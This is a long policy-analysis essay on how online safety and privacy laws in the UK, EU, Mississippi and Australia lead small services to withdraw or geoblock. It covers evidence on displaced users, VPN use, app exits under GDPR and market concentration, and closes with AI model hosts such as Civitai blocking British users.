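Article 91 of the DSA requires the Commission to report by February 2027 on how the law affects the growth of small and medium-sized enterprises. The report may provide better evidence, but if the Commission asks only firms still operating in the EU, it will miss those that left, as Ofcom's business survey did in Britain.

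### Mississippi

Mississippi's 2024 law requires services on which people socialise and post content to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, and to get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. The law exempts some types of service, such as those that mainly provide news or online games, but it has no exemption for small ones. The penalty can reach $10,000 per violation. NetChoice, a trade association, sued to stop the law, and in August 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed the state to enforce it while the case continued.

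Bluesky, a social network with tens of millions of registered accounts and a small staff, blocked Mississippi about a week later. Dreamwidth, a much smaller blogging site funded by user subscriptions, announced a block from 1 September. Either company could lift its block as easily as it imposed it, so these first reactions may not be lasting exits.

Bluesky is the most useful case for comparing laws because it had just chosen to comply with the Online Safety Act. The company said that in Britain it had to check ages only for certain content and features, and that people who declined could still use the rest of the site. In Mississippi it would have had to check every user, including adults, and keep track of which ones were children. It said its small team could not spare the resources to build the verification and parental consent systems.

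The breadth of Mississippi's duty probably explains the difference better than market size does. Mississippi has only about 4% of the UK's population, but Bluesky stayed in South Dakota and Wyoming, which together have about half as many people as Mississippi. Those two states' laws concern adult material, and Bluesky could use much the same age checks there as in Britain.

The penalties also differ. The Online Safety Act's £18 million is a single maximum, which makes it part of *R* in the inequality. Mississippi's fine per violation grows with the number of users, so it acts more like *c*, the cost per user. Suppose a site that tries to comply still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10,000 fine for each user. The expected fine is $10 per user, which may be more than a small social network earns from each one. If so, no audience in Mississippi is large enough to justify staying. A large platform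 can survive the same rule because it earns more per user and can afford better checks and lawyers.

Both companies had other motives. Bluesky objected to the law's effect on free expression, and Dreamwidth belongs to NetChoice, the association suing the state. When a firm publicly opposes a law, its withdrawal is partly a protest, as Pornhub's was in Britain, and may make the law look more expensive to obey than it is.

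Blocking a single state is also less accurate than blocking a country, because mobile networks often route traffic through another state. Soon after Bluesky began blocking Mississippi, some people outside the state could not access the service.

### Australia's under-16 rules

In December 2025, Australia banned under-16s from holding social media accounts. *Internet Age-Gates Are A Growing Global Threat* (Collings, Techdirt, 2026) lists ten platforms subject to the ban: Instagram, Facebook, Threads, Snapchat, YouTube, TikTok, Kick, Reddit, Twitch and X. They must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s out or face fines of up to A$49.5 million (about US$32 million). All ten said they would comply, although Reddit is challenging the law in court.

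The Australian law defines social media by a service's purpose and what users can do on it. It has no minimum size, so a small forum could fall within it, as it could under Mississippi's law. But the Australian authorities told the public which platforms they had in mind, and the operator of a cycling forum in Melbourne could see that the forum was not among them.

Australia's maximum fine is higher than the Online Safety Act's £18 million, yet small services there do not seem to have closed in large numbers. This weakens the idea that a very high maximum fine alone drives volunteers away. It may do so mainly when they believe the law is aimed at them. The evidence is thin, however, because nobody seems to have counted the small sites that left Australia, and the ten platforms' promises to comply are not evidence about the others.

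### The UK's ban for under-16s

The UK plans to use the same model as Australia, according to the culture department's *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026). The government's power to do so comes from the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on 29 April 2026 and, as DLA Piper reported, amends the Online Safety Act. While the bill was in Parliament, Jonathan Hall (2026), who reviews terrorism legislation for the government, warned that one proposed power could reach every internet service, including those outside the Online Safety Act. He could not tell whether the government intended this.

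The regulations that ministers laid before Parliament on 8 December 2026 are narrower. From 26 May 2027, services in scope must use highly effective age checks to keep under-16s from holding accounts. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the ban covers platforms where users can view other users' content and which have either of the following:

- an infinite feed;
- "persuasive features", such as visible likes, stories that expire or recommendation algorithms, together with a prominent way for users to interact.

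The government has not announced a size threshold. About 200 services are likely to be in scope, according to The News International's *UK social media ban for under-16s to take effect in May 2027* (2026). That is roughly 0.2% of the 100,000 or more services under the Online Safety Act, so the government evidently does not expect the ban to cover ordinary forums. But the department's description, read literally, could fit many hobby forums, because they display likes and let members reply to each other, and some popular forum software loads new posts continuously as the reader scrolls.

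KBY Technologies' *Social Media Age Limit Rises to 16 on 26 May 2027*, a technology company's guide for parents, reports that the largest services must refer themselves to Ofcom by 29 April and that Ofcom will list the large services in scope by 7 May. The list may settle whether the big platforms are in scope, but if it covers only large services, a small forum's absence from it will not prove that the forum is exempt.

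The same guide lists exempt types of service, including messaging, online gaming, e-commerce and online encyclopaedias. The e-commerce exemption gives marketplaces some relief because, as Smith noted in November, the Culture Secretary had suggested that the ban might extend to marketplaces with messaging.

A small site can also avoid the ban easily. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, reports that a platform can escape the ban by dropping the features that trigger it, for instance by replacing an infinite feed with a simple one. A forum owner can usually turn off likes in the settings. This would cost almost nothing, and children could still use the forum.

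The next set of rules may be harder on small sites. The government plans further regulations by May 2027 to stop under-16s from livestreaming and communicating with strangers. These restrictions would apply to every service with such features, unless the industry persuades the government that a service can manage those features safely for children. On most public forums, nearly everyone is a stranger. A large games company can pay for research and lobbying, while a forum run by one person would more likely drop private messages, ban under-16s or block the UK.

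### How much the size rules explain

| Law | Size rule | Maximum penalty | Known withdrawals by small services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | No minimum size; some extra duties for large services | £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is greater | At least 23 announced decisions, some later reversed, plus services that left after Ofcom contacted them |
| DSA | Firms with under 50 staff exempt from most platform duties | 6% of turnover | Few on record |
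| Mississippi | No minimum size | $10,000 per violation | Bluesky and Dreamwidth |
| Australia's under-16 ban | No minimum size; authorities named ten platforms | A$49.5 million | None known |
| UK under-16 ban | None announced; scope depends on features | £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is greater | Not yet in force |

Australia's law has no size exemption and a very large maximum fine, yet small services do not seem to have left. Exempting small services is apparently not the only way to keep them, because owners also respond to signals about whom the regulator will pursue.

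Comparing the DSA with the Online Safety Act does not isolate the effect of exempting small services, because the two cases also differ in the maximum fine, the paperwork, how prominently the regulator addressed small providers and how many people were counting closures. Each of these differences, like the size rule, would be expected to increase recorded exits from Britain, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

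A fairer test would compare how the same foreign sites respond to several laws. Bluesky provides one such comparison, which suggests that the breadth of the duty explains blocking. A researcher could also compare European forums just above and below the DSA's limit of 50 staff. That would test the exemption but would reveal little about volunteer-run forums, which are far below the limit.

### Proposals to exempt small services

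The government originally had large companies in mind. According to net.wars, the 2017 green paper behind the Act began with the idea of a levy on social media companies and only briefly mentioned treating small businesses proportionately. The Act did spare small firms the levy, since Ofcom's fees have a £250 million revenue threshold and Kendall also approved an exemption for providers with little UK revenue. But small forums had complained about other costs, not Ofcom's fees.

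Members of the House of Lords tried and failed to add broader exemptions while the Online Safety Act was still a bill. In amendments published by UK Parliament, Lord Moylan proposed exempting every provider that met the legal definition of a small or micro business. Another proposal would have exempted services with fewer than one million users. Lord Moylan also proposed exempting services run for public benefit, such as encyclopaedias and archives. Wikimedia UK's *To His Majesty's Government and the UK Parliament*, an open letter signed by libraries, civil liberties groups and others, also asked for a public-benefit exemption.

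Brown's more precise proposal would exclude a service from the user-to-user duties if it has about 15,000 monthly users or fewer and its provider reasonably believes that it poses low or no risk. Brown has in mind hill-walking forums, scout troops' discussion boards and a family's shared calendar. Ofcom could bring an individual service back in by sending its provider a notice, but only if it had evidence that the service posed more than a low risk and if imposing the duties was necessary and proportionate.

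Open Rights Group has campaigned for something similar but took longer to settle on what "small" means. In *Save our Sites*, published before the first duties took effect in March 2025, it argued that the minister could grant an exemption within weeks under existing powers. That September it was drafting an amendment for very small, low-risk sites not run for profit. *Your help is needed* (2025), from Indie and Community Web Compliance, a newsletter for people who run such sites, asked readers whether "very small" meant fewer than 100,000 users or fewer than 1,000. A year later Open Rights Group published an Online Safety (Amendment) Bill, which its *Fix the Online Safety Act* describes as exempting "certain small, low risk user-to-user services".

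The choice of threshold affects which of the sites that announced they would leave would be exempt. Urban Dead and awscommunity.social would fall well below Brown's limit. LFGSS at its peak would exceed that limit, but not one of 100,000. Lobsters had far more readers than active users, so its exemption would depend on whether the limit counts readers without accounts and whether it applies to users worldwide or only in the UK. Brown acknowledges that "user" needs a clearer definition.

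An exemption helps little if owners cannot tell whether it applies to them. Open Rights Group makes this complaint about the existing exemption for comments on a provider's own content. Ofcom's guidance encourages bloggers to think they are exempt, but the group doubts that the Act's wording covers commenters' replies to each other. Ofcom's reading is more sensible for an ordinary blog, but no court has confirmed it.

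Some members of the Lords want to go in the opposite direction. The UK Parliament's *Social Media Platforms (Ofcom Licensing) Bill [HL]* would make it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to operate a social media platform available in the UK without a licence from Ofcom. Its definition of a platform has no size test and would cover many public forums. The bill had its first reading on 7 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's list of its stages. Private member's bills like this one rarely pass without government support, but if it became law, foreign hobby sites would have a stronger reason to geoblock the UK.

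### The case against an exemption

The main objection to exempting small services is that they can be very dangerous. The Internet Watch Foundation is a charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them taken down, and the government has pointed out that 87% of the content it removed came from small and medium-sized sites. A law that exempted all such sites would not cover many of the places where these images are found.

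The figure is a strong argument against a blanket exemption, but it is weak evidence against exempting hobby forums. It counts pieces of content, and a handful of image hosts can account for a large number of them. It also covers only one kind of crime and includes medium-sized sites, which Brown would not exempt.

The 87% figure should also be compared with the share of services that are small. In the government's own cost model, 97% of firms in scope are micro, small or medium. If the sites in the Foundation's figure had the same mix of sizes, large services would make up under 3% of sites but 13% of removals, nearly five times their share. This comparison is rough, because the cost model covers only British firms and the Foundation may define size differently. Large platforms also find and delete much of this material themselves, which the Foundation's figure would not include. Still,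 the figure shows that a few small sites are very bad and that a regulator needs to be able to reach them, not that a typical small site is riskier than a typical large one.

The other worry is that exemptions could shift harm to small services. Carnegie UK's *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* warned that small sites might become harmful to escape rules that applied only to larger ones. The charity was writing about extra duties for the top category of service, but the argument applies at least as well to a full exemption. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat MP, made a similar point about the under-16 ban, telling Politics.co.uk that children might move to "smaller and potentially more harmful platforms".

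Ministers have accepted size as a test for the top category. In a House of Lords debate in February 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions) Regulations 2025*, the minister defended thresholds based on user numbers, arguing that content spreads more widely on larger services. She added that the thresholds would avoid "inadvertently categorising hundreds of small, low-risk services". The same reasoning could support exempting small services from the basic duties, but the government has not applied it to those duties.

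Instead, the government relies on Ofcom to adjust the duties to the risk. Dawes (2024) set out Ofcom's policy on small but risky services in a letter to the technology secretary six months before the first duties took effect. Services of any size with a high risk of grooming would need features that make it harder for offenders to contact children, and file-sharing services would need hash matching even if they had few users. Ofcom's taskforce would approach risky services first and move quickly to enforcement if they refused to engage. Ofcom would reserve business disruption measures for the most serious cases.

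When Ofcom applied earlier rules to video-sharing platforms based in the UK, every adult platform that had registered under them, large or small, introduced age verification, according to Dawes. But because those platforms were based in the UK, Ofcom could enforce rules against them more easily than it can against many of the sites it has since pursued.

Ofcom has also proposed measures that take account of both size and risk. Simply-Docs, which publishes legal templates, describes a plan to require tools for blocking and muting other users on smaller services that children are likely to use. A service with fewer than 700,000 monthly UK users would need these tools only if it had a high risk of harms such as grooming or harassment. For a service with between 700,000 and 7 million users, a medium risk would be enough. Ofcom can therefore make rules lighter for smaller services, but only for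 particular measures, and it cannot waive the risk assessment.

### Whether an exemption based on risk answers both sides

Staff numbers are a poor basis for exempting services from online safety law. A suicide forum or an unmoderated image board can have thousands of British users and hardly any employees, so Lord Moylan's test might have exempted some of the services Ofcom most wanted to regulate. The DSA has a milder form of this problem, because a pornography platform with ten staff can claim the exemption from the duty to protect minors but must still deal with reports of illegal content.

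Brown's proposal avoids most of these problems because it exempts a service only if it is both small and low-risk. The owner of a file-sharing site full of abuse images could not reasonably believe that it was low-risk, so the duties would apply from the start, without any notice from Ofcom. Splitting a dangerous site into ten small ones would not exempt them either. If many harmful users moved to an exempt forum, its owner would soon be unable to reasonably believe that it was low-risk.

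Open Rights Group and its allies accept that some small sites need regulating, and the group conceded in a joint briefing that a small number of community-run services may present higher risks. The two sides therefore disagree less about which sites are dangerous than about who should have to act first. At present every owner must assess the risk in writing, but under Brown's proposal most owners could do nothing until Ofcom contacted them.

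Such an exemption would reduce both *F* and *R*. An owner would need to know only roughly how many people use the site and whether it has had serious trouble, and could skip most of Ofcom's guidance. An owner who was wrong about either would not face a penalty if the belief was honest and reasonable. Foreign owners might benefit most, because a one-sentence rule can be about as convenient as a geoblock.

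The burden would fall on Ofcom. Suppose 80,000 services qualified as small and 1% of them were riskier than their owners thought. Ofcom would have to find those 800 services, nearly eight times as many as it had investigated by August 2026, and send each one a notice. A notice should take less work than an investigation, but it requires evidence, and Ofcom would get less information from services that no longer had to keep records. Harm could continue in the meantime. Ofcom already relies on complaints, outside reports and its own research to decide which small sites to approach, so the exemption would hamper it less than one might expect from these figures.

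An exemption would also remove some protections from sites that really are low-risk. Their owners would no longer have to provide a way to report content, or report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency. Most forums have a report button anyway, and Parliament could keep the duty to report to the agency for everyone, since it applies only when a provider detects such material.

The proposal is weakest on borderline sites. Lemmy.zip was well within the size limit but allowed adult content, and its owner said that complying would mean checking ages or removing that content. The owner could hardly have claimed the exemption, and exempting the site would have let children see material the Act was meant to keep from them. Owners also need to be able to predict whether their sites count as "low risk". Smith argues that people should be able to work out in advance what a law requires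 of them, and an exemption that depended on Ofcom's later opinion of a forum would bring back much of the uncertainty that made owners leave. A short list of disqualifying features, such as pornography, anonymous file uploads or private messaging with children, would be cruder than a general test of risk, but a volunteer could check a site against it in a few minutes.

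## Statistical studies of exit, displaced users and market concentration

Side-by-side comparisons of laws leave several explanations open. Researchers can narrow them down by following one market before and after a law takes effect, or by comparing places with and without the law. The best evidence of this kind on exit comes from studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018.

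GDPR restricts what firms can do with personal data and gives people rights over it, such as having it corrected or erased. It covers any firm that processes EU residents' data, wherever the firm is based. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. A small foreign app developer in 2018 therefore had much the same worries as the owner of a small foreign forum under the Online Safety Act in 2025.

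### Apps that left and apps that never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by almost a million, about 32%, by the end of 2018. AppBrain's own count of the store's apps showed a similar fall.

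New launches were harder to count than exits. The researchers found new apps through Google's suggestions of similar ones and caught only 44% in the quarter they launched, so a simple count would have shown launches falling towards the end of the period even if nothing had changed. They therefore compared only apps found within the same number of quarters after launch. On this measure, GDPR reduced the launch rate by 47%.

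Their model predicts that launches will fall before exits rise. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and can wait until the law takes effect before deciding whether to update the app. Someone planning a new app must estimate its earnings, and a law due in a year already reduces that estimate. Launches did start to fall in the second half of 2017, well before the law took effect.

Most of the apps that left had few users, so consumers probably lost little. The apps that were never launched may matter more. Halving the number of launches would also halve the number of later successes if nobody could predict which apps would succeed, but it would remove only failures if developers could predict success perfectly. The evidence is much closer to the first case, because the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European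 Union’s Data Protection Regulations*.

Janßen and colleagues also estimated that GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about 32%. That figure leaves out any privacy gains consumers do not notice, and it depends on assumptions about how easily one app can replace another.

In an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Administrative burdens were a problem for 85%, and 36% said they did not know enough about the law's details. One developer had removed several small apps to minimise risk in an uncertain legal situation, much as some forum owners did in 2025. The survey could not reach developers who had already given up.

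### Whether GDPR caused the exits

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) argues that Google may be responsible for much of the fall in the number of apps, because it began removing outdated apps and improving its review process in 2017. Apple's App Store had no similar drop, although GDPR applied there too. Kollnig and Binns think it is nearly impossible to separate the law's effect from Google's clean-up without more data from Google, and they have the same doubt about the claims about innovation.

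They also point out that the EU provides less than 20% of app revenue. A developer who found complying with GDPR too expensive could have withdrawn an app from Europe alone, which is the app store's equivalent of a geoblock. GDPR is therefore a less convincing explanation for why an app would disappear worldwide, unless the app earned so little that its owner no longer cared.

Janßen and colleagues had also studied Apple's store, but they counted launches instead of the total number of apps. Launches roughly halved in both stores, which Google's clean-up cannot explain, so the fall in launches is better supported than the exits. Both findings about Apple can be true, since a store can keep most of its existing apps while gaining fewer new ones. But something else may have slowed launches in both stores at the same time, and GDPR affected so many apps that the researchers had no good unaffected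 group for comparison.

Many apps also disappear without any new law. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) collected 958,270 apps from the Play Store in August and September 2017 and found only 33.9% still there in early 2020. Even if GDPR had removed a third of the original apps, about half of the rest must have disappeared for other reasons. Many of the apps that disappeared were probably already neglected, because half of the 2017 apps were last updated in January 2017 or earlier.

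The evidence on privacy is mixed. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* reports no such improvement in tracking. The median app contained the addresses of 9 tracker hosts in 2017 and 11 in 2020. GDPR therefore coincided with a large loss of services without clearly achieving its main purpose.

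GDPR probably discouraged launches, and it caused an unknown share of the exits. The one-third figure is best treated as an upper limit for apps and should not be applied to forums.

### Websites kept their larger suppliers

Most commercial websites rely on outside technology vendors, for example to place adverts or measure audiences. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after GDPR. In the week after the law took effect, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Sites facing larger potential penalties dropped more vendors, and sites were most likely to drop smaller vendors. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports that concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly among vendors that use personal data.

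Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that websites connected to fewer vendors and that the vendor market became more concentrated. Most vendors lost market share, while Google, the market leader, gained. Websites with audiences outside the EU also cut their connections, although GDPR did not bind them. A study that used these sites as an unaffected comparison group would therefore understate the law's effect.

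Janßen and colleagues, summarizing this research, report that the drop in vendor use was temporary. But small vendors may not have recovered even though total use did, because websites that started adding vendors again could have chosen large ones.

These results are stronger evidence of concentration than the app study because two research teams found the same pattern in different samples. They also show that concentration can rise without any firm closing. Website owners who are answerable for how their suppliers handle data have good reason to keep a well-known supplier with a legal department.

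### Where American users went

When a site blocks users in a particular place, they can get round the block, move to another site or give up. The clearest measurements come from pornography sites in the United States, where 25 states have introduced age-verification laws since January 2023. Pornhub responded by blocking access in nearly all of those states, while its two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. The American studies therefore mostly measure the effects of geoblocking by a dominant site, and provide less evidence about sites that check ages and stay open.

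In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google search data to compare states that passed age-verification laws with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of states without such laws, meant to represent what would have happened if a state had not passed one. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the main compliant site were 51% lower, searches for the main non-compliant site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

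These results are much better evidence of the direction in which users moved than of how many moved. The percentages have different baselines, so they cannot show what share of Pornhub's users moved. They also measure searches rather than visits, and Google may place someone who searches through a VPN in another state.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used the browsing records of about 550,000 American internet users to measure the effect of Pornhub's state-level blocks. They compared changes in browsing in states where Pornhub introduced a block with changes over the same weeks in states where it was still available. Their data identify a user's home state even if the user connects through a VPN.

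Before the restrictions, about half of the time that people spent on the 25 leading adult sites already went to sites that would ignore the laws. The time on sites that later restricted access divided as follows:

- 59% continued on the same sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs;
- 21% moved to non-compliant sites;
- 21% was no longer spent on adult sites.

The reduction was only about 10% of all time spent on the 25 sites. The researchers could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from time spent on restricted sites after the blocks. Users may have spent some of that time reading Pornhub's notice or passing a legitimate age check on another site.

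Users who switched spent nearly all the displaced time on XVideos and XNXX, two large sites that did not comply with the law. The researchers found no meaningful movement to sites outside the top 25. Their figures imply that the combined share of XVideos and XNXX rose from about 37% of the time spent on the top 25 to just over half.

The study covers only adults, follows them for about two months after each block and does not record private browsing. Its evidence on children is indirect and contradictory. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But on desktop computers, use fell more in households with children than in those without.

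Brown and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions from total traffic in five states with age-verification laws and ten without. These laws also have some effect in states without them. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check providers on over 500 websites in New York, which had no mandate. Most of those sites appeared to be subject to another state's law.

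### What happened to traffic in Britain

Britain's main age-check duties for pornography took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom's statutory review, *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), reports that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third between then and January 2026, based on estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb. Pornhub's refusal of new UK users did not contribute to this fall, because it began in February.

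Ofcom also compared 58 pornography sites that had either introduced checks around the deadline and kept them, or never had any. Visitor numbers fell sharply at the sites with checks and stayed broadly level at the 17 sites without them. Ten of those 17 sites grew, by between about 8% and 365%, with the largest increases at sites that had started with very little traffic.

Some users clearly moved to non-compliant sites, but the figures do not support the strongest claims about this shift. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (September 2025) called a Washington Post analysis of 90 adult sites hard evidence that age-check laws drive users to non-compliant sites and do nothing to protect children. If nearly everyone had moved to such sites, total traffic would hardly have changed, because those sites would have gained about as many visitors as the compliant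 ones lost.

Similarweb estimates that daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million before the deadline to 2.2 million, and the increase has lasted. The estimate doesn't show how many of the extra million wanted to avoid an age check, or how many were children.

The traffic estimates also miss people who were already connected to a VPN when they began browsing. Brown and colleagues found that, for every 100 hours people had spent on leading adult sites, 10 were no longer spent on any of them and 30 continued through VPNs. A researcher who could not see the VPN traffic would have reported a loss of 40 hours. Actual viewing in Britain could likewise have fallen by much less than the estimated third.

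VPN use is probably not the whole explanation. Ofcom cites a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, in which 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the duties began. Respondents may understate how much they watch, but that does not easily explain why so many reported a change.

| Evidence | Compliant sites | Non-compliant sites | VPNs |
|---|---|---|---|
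| Lang and colleagues, US searches | Down 51% | Up 48.1% | Up 23.6% |
| Brown and colleagues, US browsing time | Lost about 41% of their time | Gained about half of what compliant sites lost | Kept about 59% of compliant sites' time |
| Ofcom, UK estimates | Visitors down sharply | Broadly level on average | Daily app users up from 1.2 million to 2.2 million |

There is less evidence on whether users moved from small compliant sites to large ones. Ofcom suggests that some people may verify their age on only a few sites to avoid sharing personal data repeatedly, which would favour well-known sites. Pornhub was still Britain's most visited adult site after the deadline, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. But Ofcom's comparison of the 58 sites does not separate large compliant sites from small ones, so it cannot show whether the large ones gained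 share within that group.

Outsiders cannot easily check Ofcom's work on displacement. In early July 2026, Ofcom refused a request for its internal documents on VPN use and movement to other sites, estimating that gathering them would take more than 18 hours. The request was very broad, and Ofcom invited a narrower one.

### What children did

Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site, and half of them visited only sites with age checks. Many of the children probably met a barrier and left, since about 65% of visits lasted less than ten seconds.

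The children who kept looking could still find pornography. The panel visited 257 pornography sites, 47% of which had no age checks. Of the children who visited any, 62% had come straight from a search engine at least once. Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, before the duties began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. This illustrates displacement, but the sample is far too small to measure it.

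Sites counted as compliant because they have age checks may still fail to keep children out. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) studied 154 adult sites in four European countries and found weaknesses across the different types of age check, some of which people could exploit with few resources.

### How many pornography sites blocked Britain

According to a direct count in Ofcom's report, 64 of the UK's 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks in June 2026, 10 restricted access from the UK, and 26 still showed pornography without checks. Of the 74 sites that had either complied or withdrawn, about 14% had withdrawn. The equivalent share among services in Ofcom's enforcement record was about 70%.

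Popular pornography sites have more to lose by leaving, which probably explains much of the difference. The enforcement record also covers other kinds of service.

The number of top-100 sites with checks rose from 41 in August 2025 but has fallen steadily since January 2026. Sites without checks have become more popular and displaced some compliant ones from the list, so the count can fall even if no site removes its checks.

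Smaller sites were much less likely to comply. Ofcom grouped 226 pornography sites by their UK traffic before the deadline. By April 2026, about 90% of the busier sites had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the less visited ones. The sites without age checks could have blocked the UK or ignored the law, so the gap in compliance does not show how many withdrew.

The price of each check is unlikely to be the main reason. Among providers that gave Ofcom enough information, the median price was about 6p per check, and none paid more than 30p. Setting up the system typically cost tens of thousands of pounds, which is harder for a small site to recover. Some suppliers also charge less per check to customers that buy more, so larger sites keep some of their advantage once the system is running.

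Lost visitors may be a larger cost. The exit inequality uses the same number of users, *N*, whether a provider complies or ignores the law. But a pornography site that introduces checks loses some of its audience, so it needs more revenue from each remaining user to justify staying. Free sites that depend on advertising are likely to suffer most. One provider, however, told Ofcom that its revenue stayed stable despite the fall in traffic because its remaining users were so active.

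Smaller services, trade associations and others warned Ofcom about the burden of age checks, and some linked the costs to decisions to leave the market or block UK users. Most gave no figures. Ofcom concluded that direct costs were not prohibitive for the providers it analysed but might be harder for smaller ones to bear.

### What carries over from privacy law

The GDPR and the Online Safety Act are both long, apply to foreign providers and set maximum fines that a small provider could never pay. The German developers' complaints about paperwork and uncertainty closely resemble those of British forum owners. The GDPR studies are therefore reasonable evidence that fixed compliance costs and legal risk can discourage small providers, especially from starting something new.

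The GDPR studies are much weaker evidence of how many forums will close. GDPR raised costs and reduced income by restricting the use of personal data for targeted advertising. Among the surveyed developers who relied on adverts, 38% reported lower revenue. A volunteer forum with no adverts has no such income to lose. Its safety duties concern what members post, so its continuing costs depend more on how much trouble those members cause.

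The laws also cover different services. GDPR can apply to a calculator app that collects data for advertisers, but the Online Safety Act's user-to-user duties don't apply to that app unless people can share content on it. Many of the apps that disappeared from the Play Store would not have been subject to the Act.

An old app is easier to give up than an active forum. A developer may have several apps and little contact with their users, while forum owners often know their members, who may plead with them to reconsider. LFGSS and the Hamster Forum both came back. But an app developer is more likely to have a company that limits personal liability.

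The findings on website vendors may apply most directly to companies that sell safety tools. All but one of the pornography services that Ofcom analysed used outside suppliers for age checks, and many chose a supplier partly for its approach to privacy. As with GDPR, a nervous site owner has a reason to choose an established supplier. Safety laws could therefore concentrate the market for age checks even if they had no effect on the number of forums.

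### Three routes to concentration

A law can increase market concentration by making small firms leave, discouraging new ones from starting, or moving users from small firms to large ones. Each effect needs separate evidence because the three happen at different speeds and show up differently in data.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. It ranges from almost 0, for a market with many tiny firms, to 1, for a monopoly. Suppose one platform has 60% of the time people spend on online discussion, two others have 15% each, and 1,000 small forums share the remaining 10% equally. The index is about 0.405, and the forums contribute almost nothing to it.

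If 22 of those forums closed (the number on Neil Brown's list) and all their members moved to the largest platform, the index would rise by less than 1%. If 500 closed, it would rise by about 15%. The known closures are therefore unlikely to have changed concentration much, especially since the farewell notices suggest that some members did not move to a large platform.

A concentration index also measures little of what the members lost. A support group for separated fathers may be irreplaceable to its members even if its market share is too small to noticeably affect the index.

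Reduced entry lowers the number of forums more slowly than exit does. In the long run, the number of forums equals the number that start each year divided by the share that close each year. Suppose there are 1,000 forums, and each year a quarter close and 250 new ones replace them. If a law halves the number of new forums to 125 but doesn't change the share that close, 875 forums will be left after one year and about 711 after three, and the total will eventually settle at 500.

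The number of forums closing each year would fall during this decline, from 250 in the first year to about 195 in the third, because fewer forums would be left. Someone who counted only closures could conclude that the law was doing less harm each year, even though the number of forums kept falling.

The Play Store study suggests that reduced entry deserves more attention than it has received in the debate about British forums, and that some of the services that never launched would have become popular. But forums differ from apps, and many people had stopped launching independent forums well before the Online Safety Act. To isolate the Act's effect, a researcher would need to compare launches of British forums with launches in countries without a similar law, and allow for the general move to large platforms.

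The vendor studies are the strongest evidence that a law can shift market share. Large vendors gained at the expense of small ones. Among pornography sites, how a site responded to the law mattered as well as its size. XVideos and XNXX gained in the United States because they were well known and still accessible. Some small sites aimed at British users grew after the deadline for age checks because they had none.

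The remedies differ too. An exemption for small, low-risk services could reduce closures and encourage people to start new ones, but it would not help a compliant pornography site that is losing visitors to competitors without age checks. That site needs Ofcom to enforce the rules against those competitors, or an age check that deters fewer adults.

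## AI services and open-model hosts that have withdrawn

AI services have also blocked British users because of the Online Safety Act. The best known is Civitai, a model host where users upload, share or run AI models. Janitor AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, blocked the UK too, as did a "nudification" service, which turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Other AI developers withdraw through their licences, which give people or firms in some territories no right to use a model that anyone can download.

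### How the Act applies to AI services

The Act regulates AI services through its ordinary categories, which the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* lists as user-to-user services, search services and services featuring pornographic content. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* applies the same categories to chatbots. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography may therefore fall outside the Act, but a site where users publish chatbots for each other is a user-to-user service. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* adds that AI-generated content counts as user-generated once users share it on such a service.

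Model hosts are in scope if they have links with the UK. The Act defines content to include "data of any description", which covers a model file that one user uploads and another can download. A host would therefore be a user-to-user service even if it banned all pictures and comments.

### Civitai's notice

Civitai, founded in 2022 and based in Boise, Idaho, mainly hosts models that generate images. Many are LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a larger model a particular style, object or person. Users also post pictures, review each other's models, and generate images on Civitai's servers with an on-site currency called Buzz. The site had 3 million registered users by November 2023 and about 23 million visits a month in spring 2024. The company was much smaller than that audience suggests. It had raised $5.1 million, according to *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop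 Abuse*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media.

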